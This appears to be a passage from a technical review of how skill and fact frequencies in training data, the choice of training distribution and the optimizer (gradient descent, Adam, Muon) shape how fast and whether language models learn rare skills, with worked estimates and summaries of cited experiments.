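This reduces the error by a constant factor, but the error still falls with the same power of N. The calculation assumes that every skill has the same β. If β differs, the skills with the smallest β account for more and more of the error as N grows, and the best distribution gives them an increasing share of the data. With one skill at β = 0.5 and another at β = 1, the share for the skill with β = 1 shrinks as N^(−1/4), so it falls to a tenth of its earlier value when the data grows 10,000-fold.

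González and Abu-Mostafa had already shown, in *Mismatched training and test distributions can outperform matched ones* (2015), that a mismatch can help. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for three or more independent skills, some mismatch helps for almost every test distribution, unless practice makes no difference to any skill. The exceptions have measure zero, so a test distribution drawn at random would almost surely not be one of them. A uniform test of equally hard skills can be an exception, since the formula above then gives q = p.

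### Leaving out the rarest skills

The formula gives every skill some share of the examples because, when error falls as a power of the number of examples, the first few reduce it so much that no skill should be left out. But if error falls exponentially and the total number of examples is small, it is better to divide them among fewer skills.

Consider a learner that remembers a fact after a single encounter. N random examples all miss fact i with a probability of about exp(−q_i·N). The first bit of practice on the fact now lowers the test error by a limited amount, proportional to p_i, and for a very rare fact this may be less than the same practice would achieve elsewhere. Equalising the rates as before gives

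q_i = ln(p_i/λ)/N if p_i is above λ, and q_i = 0 otherwise

where the cut-off λ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to one.

With 120 facts, a test with a = 1.5 and a budget of 60 examples, the best training distribution ignores the 78 rarest facts and leaves a test error of about 11%. Sampling from the test distribution leaves about 18%, and uniform sampling leaves 61%. A developer with little data who cared only about the average score would therefore do best to leave the rarest facts out of training. The best distribution includes every fact once the budget exceeds about 175 examples, and it is close to uniform when the budget is very large.

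If there are more facts than examples, the training distribution even changes the exponent relating error to the number of examples, N. *Shift is Good* shows that for a test with *a* above 1, the error falls as N^(−(a−1)/a) when training matches the test, and as N^(−(a−1)) with the best training distribution. At *a* = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many examples when training matches the test and four times as many with the best distribution.

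### Limited room, and data from several sources

These results assume that learning one skill never takes anything away from another, but skills compete in a network with room for only some of them. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) extends the Quantization Model to training data from several sources, such as books and code, which share their common skills but not their rare ones. The network fills its capacity with the skills that lower its training loss most. If capacity is the only limit, the best mixing ratios are those of the target, because they make the training loss the same as the target loss.

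Dai and Zheng note that this contradicts practice, where the best mixture often differs substantially from the target. They therefore add a second term, in which the loss on each source also falls as a power of the number of examples from it. This moves the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn. They tested both versions against 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. On mixtures held out from the fit, the average error in the predicted loss was 2.1% with the capacity term alone and 1.5% with both terms.

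Adding a second source can also make the loss fall with a better exponent, but only under narrow conditions. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives these conditions for linear regression. The target data varies strongly in a few directions and weakly in many, with variances that follow a power law, and the auxiliary data follows a flatter power law. Combining the two improves the loss exponent if the auxiliary power law's exponent is smaller by more than 1 and the auxiliary dataset grows at the right rate relative to the target dataset. In one simulated task, the power-law exponents are 3.2 for the target data and 1.2 for the auxiliary data. If the auxiliary dataset's size grows as the 0.8th power of the target dataset's size, the formulas give an error that falls with exponent 0.77 on target data alone, 0.80 on auxiliary data alone and 0.90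 on both.

They also trained a language model with 81.5 million parameters on 4 to 20 million tokens from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, plus text from six other sources. The other text contained relatively more of the tokens that are rare on StackExchange. Mixing improved the trend when the amount of other text grew as the 1.25th power of the amount of StackExchange text, but not noticeably when the exponent was 0.75 or 1.75. In the theory, the useful range of exponents ends at 1, so the results match it only qualitatively.

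### Problems that combine four skills

These calculations leave out the advantage a steeper distribution has when a problem's answer depends on several skills at once, as in the task with hidden signs. The table extends the earlier estimates for that task (120 skills, four per problem, η = 0.1, r = 0.1) to more exponents. From here on, p_i again means the frequency in training.

| Exponent a | Steps to leave the flat start | Further steps until the rarest skill is 95% learned | Total |
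|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800,000 | 900 | 1,800,000 |
| 0.5 | 765,000 | 1,700 | 767,000 |
| 0.75 | 196,000 | 2,700 | 199,000 |
| 1 | 39,000 | 4,800 | 44,000 |
| 1.25 | 9,200 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 176,000 | 177,000 |

The learner spends nearly all its time at the flat start when the exponent is small, and waiting for the rarest skills when it is large. The settings are arbitrary, so 1.25 has no special significance. The best exponent rises with the number of skills per problem, because each additional unknown skill weakens the initial signal. With six skills per problem, training would take about 180,000 steps in total at a = 2 and about 510,000 at a = 1.5.

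Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *The Power of Power Law*, using the small transformer that composes four rearrangements of five objects. They trained it for 200,000 steps at each of five power-law exponents. The loss hardly moved at 0.5 and 0.75, but the network learned the task at 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The run at 1.5 improved fastest at first but had fallen behind by the end, because the rarest rearrangements seldom came up.

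All five runs began from the same initial parameters. With different ones, the run with a = 0.75 might have succeeded or the run with a = 1 might have failed, so the experiment locates the boundary only roughly. The learning rate also fell to a tenth of its peak during each run, which made a stalled run less likely to start learning late in training. The average curves weight rearrangements by their training frequency, so the average for a = 1.5 mostly reflects the common rearrangements. The separate curves for each fifth of the list allow a fairer comparison between exponents.

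### Which skills are common, and how finely frequencies differ

In the exponent runs, the rearrangements were ranked from most to least common in lexicographical (dictionary) order, beginning with the one that leaves every object in place. The 24 most common ones therefore all leave the first object where it is. Carrying out any four of these in turn gives another of the 24, so the top fifth of the list is a complete version of the task with four objects instead of five. This probably makes the first stage easier.

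When Wang and colleagues ranked the rearrangements at random, the network no longer learned the task with a = 1. It still learned with a = 1.5, though slightly more slowly than when the rearrangements were ranked in lexicographical order. With a = 1.5, it also learned when that order was reversed, which made the do-nothing rearrangement the rarest. A convenient set of common skills therefore lowers the exponent the network needs, but it can't be the whole reason uneven data helps.

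Wang and colleagues also tried coarser distributions by dividing the list of rearrangements into 5, 10, 20, 40 or 60 equal groups. The groups' frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.5, and all rearrangements within a group were equally common. The network learned faster with more groups. They conjecture that fine differences in frequency improve the loss landscape, but they leave a precise study to later work.

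A simpler possible explanation is that grouping also makes the distribution less uneven overall. With five groups, the most common rearrangement gets 2.4% of draws instead of 41%. The chance that two draws match, which sets the strength of the initial signal in the hidden-sign task, is 1.6% with five groups, 11% with sixty and 20% with no grouping. To isolate the effect of fineness, an experiment would have to raise the exponent for the coarser distributions until this chance was the same for every distribution.

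### Combinations that never occur in training

Each run used 51.2 million problems, each with four draws. The table shows the expected number of these problems that include rearrangements from the rarest fifth of the list.

| Exponent a | At least one from the rarest fifth | One from the rarest fifth and three from the commonest | All four from the rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 328,000 | 82,000 |
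| 1 | 8.0 million | 2.9 million | 150 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 million | 1.4 million | 0.3 |

At a = 1.5, rearrangements in the rarest fifth are drawn 23 times less often than under uniform sampling, but problems that combine one of them with three from the most common fifth appear four times as often. Once the network has learned the common rearrangements, it learns the most about a rare one from these problems.

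Most training runs at a = 1.5 would include none of the 331,776 possible problems made up entirely of rearrangements from the rarest fifth. Problems with at least two such rearrangements make up 18% of a uniform test but only 0.05% of the training data. Since the network solved the uniform test almost perfectly, it can't have relied on remembering whole combinations. It had to learn what each rare rearrangement does from problems where the other three were mostly common, and then apply several rare ones together.

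So the training data has to include every part, each combined with parts the network already knows, but it need not include every combination. For a task like this, the fact that a combination is missing from the training data is poor evidence that a model can't handle it. It is stronger evidence if one of the parts never appears in any combination, as Karmim and colleagues found.

### When a flat, steep or changing distribution helps

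A flatter distribution is likely to be better when a model can practise each skill by itself, even inside a longer problem. In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50 million parameters on problems that chain 10 to 50 skills out of 100,000. Skill frequencies roughly followed a power law with a = 1.5, and the model wrote out every intermediate result. When they replaced 30% of the training data with single-skill examples drawn uniformly, the model reached the same accuracy with about 2.5 times fewer tokens, even though the test still followed the power law. Weak skills matter more in long chains because errors accumulate, so a model that gets 99% of steps right completes only 61% of 50-step chains without an error. The added examples were also short and showed each skill in isolation, so the flatter distribution may not explain all of the improvement.

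Evenly distributed data also helps when models can use frequency as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies how language models learn to compare entities such as countries or people. When the entities in ordinary text followed Zipf's law, the models went through an early phase of relying on each entity's frequency and never entirely stopped. The ability to compare emerged earliest and became strongest when entities were equally common in both the ordinary text and the added task data. It was weakest when both followed Zipf's law.

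The case for a steep distribution is strongest when the model must learn several unknown skills from one final answer. As in the hidden-sign task, the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of information. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) similarly argues that an efficient learner may be unable to learn some families of functions of true-or-false inputs when the training and test distributions match, even though it can learn them from a different training distribution.

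Making the distribution more uneven need not make rare skills harder to learn. In *Positive Distribution Shift*, Medvedev and colleagues consider parity on d bits, each +1 or −1. In half of their training examples, each bit is −1 with probability 1/d, so typically about one bit differs from the rest, and the answer shows whether that bit counts toward the parity. The other half are drawn uniformly, like the test examples. An efficient algorithm can then learn any parity from roughly d² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, even if some answers are wrong. They argue that this requires the overall mixture but not a particular order of examples.

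They also warn that if the designer chooses the training distribution with the target function in mind, the frequencies can encode the function, and a specially built network can recover it from them without learning from the answers at all. Wang and colleagues rule this out for their main result by using random rankings.

The same idea would suit the rearrangement task. If half the problems came from a power law with a = 1.5 and half from uniform sampling, the initial signal would be about half as strong as with the power law alone, but the rarest rearrangement would appear in one of every 231 problems on average instead of one in 3,195. Wang and colleagues' ablations do not include such a mixture.

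Another option is to begin with a steep distribution and flatten it later. By the same rough estimates as in the table for hidden signs, a learner could train at a = 1.5 for 6,000 steps, switch to uniform sampling and finish after about 7,000, compared with 19,000 for the best fixed exponent listed. Switching too early would put the learner back on a plateau, because a learner that knows only the ten most common skills handles most draws at a = 1.5 but only one in twelve under uniform sampling.

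Wang and colleagues tried a different kind of schedule, raising the number of rearrangements per problem from one to four during training. With uniform sampling, the loss still went through noticeable plateaus. Power-law sampling made them much shorter, so combining the two methods worked better than using the schedule alone.

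## Does the optimizer change how far rare skills lag behind?

The 1/p rule describes plain gradient descent, where every step is proportional to the gradient. Most developers train language models with Adam instead, and some use a newer optimizer called Muon. Both enlarge small gradients relative to large ones, so rare words and facts lag much less, provided the batches are large enough to contain them. We don't know whether the same holds for skills that need several steps of computation.

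### What each optimizer does with a small gradient

Suppose a tenth of training examples need one skill and one in 10,000 needs another. Suppose also that each skill has its own parameter, and that every example that needs a skill produces a gradient of the same size on that skill's parameter. Gradient descent then moves the common skill's parameter 1,000 times as fast.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount η at each step. Given the exact average gradient, it moves both parameters equally fast. But once a parameter is within η of its best value, it jumps back and forth across that value, so an accurate result requires a small η and therefore many steps.

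Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Its step is

η × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

If a gradient is small but steady, the numerator and denominator shrink together and the step stays close to η, as in sign descent. But a rare skill's gradient is unsteady when batches are small. With batches of 256, the rarer skill is missing from about 39 batches out of 40, and its occasional large gradients raise the denominator more than the numerator. The average step is then about 0.98η for the common skill and 0.16η for the rare one, so the common parameter moves about six times as fast as the rare one, instead of 1,000 times.

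Adam's average of squared gradients covers about the last 1/(1 − β2) steps, where β2 is a setting such as 0.999. If a skill comes up much less than once in that many steps, each occurrence moves its parameter by roughly the same amount, and the learning time is again proportional to 1/p.

Muon works on whole matrices of parameters. Any gradient matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction in a layer's input to one direction in its output:

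gradient = s_1·(pattern 1) + s_2·(pattern 2) + …

The strengths s_1, s_2 and so on are the singular values. If each fact has its own pattern, a common fact has a large strength and a rare fact has a small one. Muon keeps the patterns but sets every strength to 1, so every fact in the gradient gets an equally large update.

### Rare words under gradient descent and Adam

The link between optimizers and rare words goes back to *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* by Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024). They trained GPT2-Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles and sorted the words to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. With gradient descent on random batches, the loss on the rarest group hardly fell in 15,000 steps, whereas with Adam the loss fell in every group.

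Rare words together make up a large share of text, so slow progress on them keeps the average loss high. Imbalance alone would not have this effect. If 99% of examples belong to one class and 1% to another, a model that learns nothing about the second class still does well on average.

To test whether language itself was responsible, the researchers altered MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each by putting a barcode in the corner of existing images. Half of the data then belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. In a much longer run, gradient descent eventually succeeded too.

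The gap also appeared with gradients computed from the full dataset, so random batches can't be its only cause. Taking the sign of each gradient component, known as sign descent, helped more than rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length, and it behaved much like Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent.

Kunstner and colleagues don't consider imbalance the only reason Adam does better than gradient descent. Imbalance also doesn't always slow gradient descent, which can fit all classes quickly when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so that learning one example doesn't affect the rest.

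### Why Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent

Kunstner and Bach calculated how many steps a linear model needs to learn to predict each token from the one before. The model has a d × d table of weights, where d is the vocabulary size, and trains on squared error with exact gradients. Token frequencies follow a power law with exponent a. So do the frequencies of the tokens that can follow a given token, once sorted. Let ε be the fraction of the initial excess loss that remains. Ignoring constants, gradient descent needs

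- d^a × log(1/ε) steps if a is below 1
- d^(1−ε) steps if a is 1
- (1/ε)^(a/(a−1)) steps if a is above 1, which is the power law for long lists of skills.

The middle case follows from how Zipf's law spreads out the loss. After t steps, gradient descent has learned roughly what follows the 2t most common tokens. At a = 1, ranks 10 to 100 have about the same joint frequency as ranks 100 to 1,000, so the learned share grows with the logarithm of t:

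1 − ε ≈ ln(2t) / ln(d), and therefore t ≈ ½·d^(1−ε)

A rough solution takes few steps, but an accurate one takes a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size. Zipf's law is the worst case because the tokens in its tail are very rare but together account for much of the loss. In a flatter distribution, the rarest token is closer in frequency to the most common one, and in a steeper distribution, the rarest tokens hardly affect the loss.

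Sign descent learns what follows a rare token as fast as what follows a common one, but it overshoots. To move the largest weights far enough in T steps, the step size η must be proportional to 1/T. Each of the d weights for a given token then ends up off by about η/2, so the sum of their squared errors is proportional to d/T². Keeping this sum small takes a number of steps proportional to √d, for any a above 0.5.

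The table gives approximate step counts for 32,000 tokens, calculated from Kunstner and Bach's equations with the best fixed η for sign descent.

| Exponent a | Gradient descent, 10% of the loss left | Sign descent, 10% left | Gradient descent, 1% left | Sign descent, 1% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 46 | 270 | 255 |
| 1 | 3,800 | 200 | 23,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 15 | 260 | 1,450 | 860 |

At a = 2, gradient descent reaches 10% far sooner than sign descent. It reaches 1% later, but would get there first with a vocabulary four times as large, because only sign descent needs more steps as the vocabulary grows. These figures are for the training loss, but sign descent would be well ahead on a test that weights all tokens equally. When gradient descent reaches 10% at a = 2, it has learned what follows only the five or so most common tokens.

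Kunstner and Bach checked the theory on OpenWebText with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens. Both optimizers came close to the theoretical curves, and the number of steps grew with vocabulary size roughly as predicted. They put the advantage of sign descent at about 100-fold for common vocabulary sizes. This is high for moderate accuracy, since the table shows a 19-fold advantage at 10% and a 33-fold advantage at 1%.

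Language models use softmax and a different loss, so squared error is a simplification. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for a softmax model that learns only how common each token is. When token frequencies follow Zipf's law and the learning rate doesn't depend on d, gradient descent needs at least about d^(1−Aε) steps, where A is a constant and ε is now the excess loss. For sign descent, about (log d)²/ε steps are enough.

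### Small batches reduce the advantage

Yadav and colleagues also trained the same 10,000-token softmax model on random batches. Sign descent did worse than gradient descent with batches of 64 and 1,024, and better only with batches of 32,768. When a batch doesn't contain a rare token, the gradient pushes the model's score for that token down slightly. Sign descent makes this downward step as large as the upward step it takes when the token does appear.

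Yadav and colleagues also cite work by Sreckovic and colleagues, who found in 2025 that carefully tuned gradient descent can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. This finding qualifies the results from full-batch training. They also cite Glentis and colleagues, who in 2026 attributed much of Adam's advantage to gradient descent becoming unstable at the high learning rates it would need.

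Another objection is that Adam can settle on too low a probability for rare tokens. In gradient descent, the many small downward pushes and the few large upward ones cancel when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides each push by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A large upward push raises that average immediately, which shrinks the push itself. As the average decays, later downward pushes are reduced less, so the pushes balance at a lower probability.

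Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derived the size of the error for a version of Adam without momentum and a token that appears at regular intervals. With batch size B, let

κ = (1 − β2) / (p × B)

Let κ be the gap between a token's appearances divided by the length of Adam's memory. For long gaps, the model's predicted probability for the token is κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times the true probability, which is 77% of it at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the steps that raise the prediction and the steps that lower it alike. When tokens appeared at random intervals, the error at large κ was even greater than the formula gives.

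When trained on artificial data in batches of 256 using Adam with β2 = 0.95, a small language model predicted rare tokens at about 7% of their true frequency on average. With β2 = 0.999, it predicted them at about 94%. Gradient descent matched the true distribution best overall. But with larger batches of four million tokens and β2 = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. Kar considers it an open question whether the error matters in large language models.

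### Muon and rare facts

Adam normalizes the update to each parameter separately, but a network usually spreads a fact over many parameters that also store other facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether treating each matrix as a whole, as Muon does, helps with rare facts.

To find which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. In a transformer's attention layers, query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model uses, while value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Feed-forward layers then process the result. Earlier research had identified the value, output and feed-forward matrices as the main places where transformers store facts.

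| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so parameter count can't explain the difference between them. But the losses alone don't show whether the improvement comes from rare facts. A second experiment tested this with invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, where how often each person appeared followed a power law. All the optimizers learned the most common people almost perfectly. On the rarest, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did much better than Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices kept most of this benefit, but using it only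 for queries and keys helped little.

Wang and colleagues then proved a result for a single matrix that stores K facts, each with its own perpendicular input and output directions. The facts form two groups, one more common than the other. The optimizer takes one step, long enough for the model to give the best-learned fact a probability of at least 1 − ε. With Muon, the worst-learned fact has nearly the same probability. With gradient descent, its probability approaches zero as K grows, falling roughly as K^(−0.94) if a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the examples.

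Sign descent, which stands in for Adam here, can do as well as Muon if different facts use different parameters. If their parameters overlap in certain ways, the probability of the worst-learned fact falls as K^(−0.3). *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when facts share parameters, the common ones largely determine the sign of each gradient component. This is much like the explanation of the domino effect.

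Li and colleagues extended the analysis to many frequency groups and noisy answers. If the group frequencies follow a power law with exponent a above 1, the excess loss after T steps falls no faster than T^(−(a−1)/a) with gradient descent, but at least as fast as T^(−2) with Muon, ignoring logarithms. At a = 1.5, the bound for gradient descent is T^(−0.33). In language models with about 100 million parameters, the loss also fell more steeply under Muon than under gradient descent as the amount of data grew. They did not include Adam in that comparison.

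Both proofs assume that facts have perpendicular directions, so a matrix can't hold more facts than it has dimensions. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by giving facts random, overlapping directions in m dimensions. After one step with the exact gradient, Muon stores about the m^(1 + 1/(2a)) most common facts and gradient descent about m^(1/(2a)). For m = 1,000 and a = 1.5, that is about 10,000 facts for Muon and 10 for gradient descent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

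Muon's advantage requires large batches. No optimizer can reliably learn a fact from a batch that doesn't contain it, and a batch of B examples covers only about the B^(1/a) most common facts. In this example, increasing the batch size stops helping gradient descent at about 30 examples, but it continues to help Muon up to about a million.

The lead also shrinks after the first few steps. In a simplified analysis that treats each fact as either fully learned or untouched, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate needs three steps to store m facts at a = 1.5. After that, both methods add facts at a similar rate. Kim and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which such optimizers had their largest lead over Adam in short training runs.

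### Skills that need several steps of computation

These studies measure how well models predict words, classify images and recall facts. In each, an example of the rare item directly shows the right answer, and the optimizer only has to make use of a small gradient. In an earlier version of their paper, Kunstner and colleagues speculated that the rules needed to understand a paragraph may also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and that Adam might help with those too. However, they tested only next-token prediction.

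The closest evidence comes from sparse parity, where the network has to discover a computation. Adam greatly reduced the delay in learning rare skills, but each example needed only one skill.

When an answer depends on several unknown skills, the gradient for one skill can also be small because the learner handles the others poorly. In the task with hidden signs, the gradient for a skill is proportional to p_j × A^(k−1), where A measures how well the learner handles the other skills. An optimizer could enlarge an exact gradient however small either factor was. But when gradients are estimated from batches, A^(k−1) may be so small at the start that random variation between examples hides the signal, and rescaling the gradient enlarges that variation too. The lower bound for uniform sampling should therefore be just as much of an obstacle for Adam and Muon, which start from the same noisy gradients.

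An optimizer is more likely to help once the model knows the common skills, since rare skills then lag mainly because p_j is small, as rare facts do. To test this directly, one could train the same network to compose rearrangements at a = 1.5 with gradient descent, Adam and Muon, then compare how long the network takes to start learning with each optimizer and how much longer it takes to learn the rarest fifth of the skills.

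## Will a rare skill always be learned if training lasts long enough?

A model may never learn a rare skill, however long it trains, either because it uses its limited capacity for something more valuable or because it keeps losing what it learned from one example before the next one arrives. In one experiment, a small model had still not learned a set of facts after seeing each of them about 3,000 times. In the simplest theory, a model eventually learns every skill that comes up in training, but this theory assumes that nothing undoes the progress it makes on each example.

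### How to tell slow learning from no learning

The logistic curve has a long plateau, so a model that is slowly learning a rare skill can look the same for a whole training run as one that will never learn it. Failure at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the model would never learn the skill.

Measuring how the learning time changes as the skill becomes rarer is more informative. Under the 1/p rule, the model needs the same number of examples of the skill however rare it is. If the number rises as the skill becomes rarer, something is blocking or undoing the model's progress. If it rises without limit, there is a frequency below which the model never learns the skill. No finite run can prove that the model will never learn it, but failure in a run many times longer than the 1/p rule requires can make that likely.

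Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that ordinary scaling laws already imply permanent failures. These laws describe the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

loss = L_0 + A/N^x + B/D^y

where L_0, A, B and the exponents are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term, but the middle one remains, so a small model's loss levels off above L_0. With the Chinchilla exponents (x = 0.34 and y = 0.28), a model about ten times larger, trained with the best split of compute between size and data, reaches a loss that the smaller one could never match. The argument assumes that the formula holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. It also doesn't reveal whether the smaller model lacks certain skills entirely or is slightly worse at many of them.

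### Facts that a model has room for but does not store

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to look for permanent failures to learn. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in about 100 tokens, and its sentences changed in order and wording each time it appeared. They mixed the biographies with web text and varied the biographies' share of the training data, called the mixing ratio. They tested whether a model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

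A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Guessing would get about 0.4% of the facts right. Averaged over three runs with similar results, the model got 0.8% right at a mixing ratio of 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached about 80% at 0.4.

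Gu and colleagues extended the runs at a ratio of 0.2 to check whether the models only needed more training. The smaller model trained on 512 billion tokens and had about 3,000 exposures to each biography, while the larger one had about 200. Recall stayed near zero for both. In the other experiments with invented facts, most of the improvement in recall had come within 100 to 300 exposures.

They also measured how long the smaller model took to reach a given accuracy. Between ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to 1/ratio, as the 1/p rule predicts. Below 0.4, it grew faster. They fitted a power law and an exponential curve to the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy at ratios of 0.3 and above. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted and more than twice as many as the exponential predicted. At 0.2, the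 model was still far from 40% accuracy when training stopped at 256 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether it would have reached that level with more training.

Learning a fact depends on how often the fact itself appears, which can be very rarely even when its source is large. At a ratio of 0.2, the 320,000 biographies share a fifth of the training data, so each biography makes up one part in 1.6 million of the text and appears once in about 150 training steps. A single fact, such as a person's birthplace, gets about one token in 8 million. One of Gu and colleagues' two remedies was to remove about half of the biographies while keeping the ratio at 0.2. The 410-million-parameter model then learned many of the facts that remained.

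### The knapsack argument

The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store the biographies. Specifying a birth date takes about 15 bits of information, and specifying all five facts about a person takes about 46 bits. For 320,000 people, the total is roughly 15 million bits. Earlier research found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give this model a capacity of 140 million bits.

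Gu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the model to a person packing a knapsack, who leaves out an item that would fit because other items are worth more. Suppose a fact takes H bits to store and appears with probability p. Knowing it lowers the average training loss by p × H bits, or p bits for each bit of capacity used.

The model could spend the same bit on web text instead. Let M be the model's capacity, and suppose that the loss on web text falls as A × M^(−x) above its minimum. If r is the mixing ratio, one more bit spent on web text lowers the training loss by

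(1 − r) × x × A / M^(x+1)

A model that makes the best use of its capacity stores the facts only if p is larger than this. The more capacity it has, the less the next bit of web text is worth, because it has already learned the most useful patterns. The critical frequency of a fact therefore falls with model size as

critical p ∝ 1 / M^(x+1)

The same argument explains why accuracy rises so abruptly. All the biographies are equally common, so every bit used to store them has the same value. Once any are worth storing, the model should keep adding more until it has them all.

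If K facts are equally common, each fact's frequency is proportional to r/K. At small ratios, the critical mixing ratio is therefore proportional to K / M^(x+1), a power law in model size.

To test the predicted exponent, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more common than others and recorded the frequency at which each model's accuracy first fell below 80%. This critical frequency fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 1.15. The theory had predicted 1.28, based on the loss on web text. The measured exponent implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

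The pattern also appeared in published models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often a topic appears in training data. The popularity a topic needed for models to reach 60% accuracy on it fell with model size, roughly following a power law, although the slope differed between families. The relation is too loose for precise inferences. An estimate of GPT-4's size based on it had a 95% confidence interval of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

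The theory fits the two original thresholds less well. If the critical ratio is about 0.3 for the 70-million-parameter model, the formula predicts about 0.15 for the larger model with four times as many biographies, but that model still failed at 0.3. Slow learning may explain part of this failure, because the theory describes fully trained models and the larger model had seen each biography only about 75 times at that ratio. This explanation is much less plausible for the smaller model, which had 3,000 exposures in its long training run.

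### Thresholds for procedures

Thresholds also appeared when models had to learn a computation. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the result with web text. Accuracy again stayed low until the mixing ratio or model size was large enough.

In a typical run with a ratio of 0.4, a model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible slope problems and still solved 60% of randomly drawn ones, so it can't have relied on memorized answers. In another task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples at a ratio of 0.5, but failed at low ratios.

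The knapsack theory doesn't fully cover these results, because its calculations are about storing separate facts. A short procedure may take little information to describe but many neurons to carry out. Both tasks are also simple, and Gu and colleagues leave more complex reasoning to later work. They expect the threshold to be less visible in real collections such as Wikipedia, where some items are harder to learn than others and each may have its own critical frequency.

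### Learning something and losing it again

The knapsack argument compares finished models and doesn't cover how training produces them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had already observed one way a model can fail to make progress, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional people and places into the training data. Each exposure immediately raised the probability the model gave the new facts. The gain then faded roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps since the exposure.

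From this they proposed a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts. They estimated the interval by extrapolating the fading curves and did not directly observe a model permanently failing to learn a fact. They cautioned that the real threshold probably varies between kinds of facts.

Huang and colleagues worked out how this loss depends on model size. In their artificial setting, a network learns 32 tasks through a shared layer of N neurons. Each task depends on several features, some of which affect the answer more than others. A feature's utility is

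utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

The best network of width N provably represents the N features with the highest utility. If a task makes up 25% of the data and its tenth feature is a hundredth as strong as its first, that tenth feature has the same utility as the first feature of a task that makes up 0.25% of the data. A narrow network therefore refines its answers on the common task before it represents anything about the rare one.

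The critical width for a rare feature is the width at which the least useful common feature in the network is no more useful than the rare one. If the strength of a task's features falls as 1/j², where j is the feature's rank, and all 32 tasks are equally common, 32 neurons are enough to give each task its main feature. If task frequencies instead follow a power law with exponent a, the rarest task needs a width of about 44 neurons at a = 1 and about 114 at a = 2. A steeper distribution therefore also increases the width a network needs to learn the rarest task at all.

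An example with a single neuron shows why a narrow network makes no lasting progress. The neuron can point towards a common task or a rare one, at right angles to each other. Let θ be the small angle by which it has turned from the common task towards the rare one, and let η be the learning rate. A rare example multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, and a common example multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. After G common examples in a row, what remains is

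θ × (1 − 2η)^G ≈ θ × exp(−2ηG)

If η is 0.01 and nine out of ten examples are common, θ shrinks by about 15% over every ten examples. More training only moves the neuron closer to the common task. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron came to specialise in a different task, and training no longer overwrote the rare one.

In a wider network, the neurons first learn the common tasks well. The gradients for those tasks then become small and stop disturbing the rest of the network, which is similar to the domino effect. A narrow network never reaches this point because it has too few neurons to remove the remaining errors on the common tasks.

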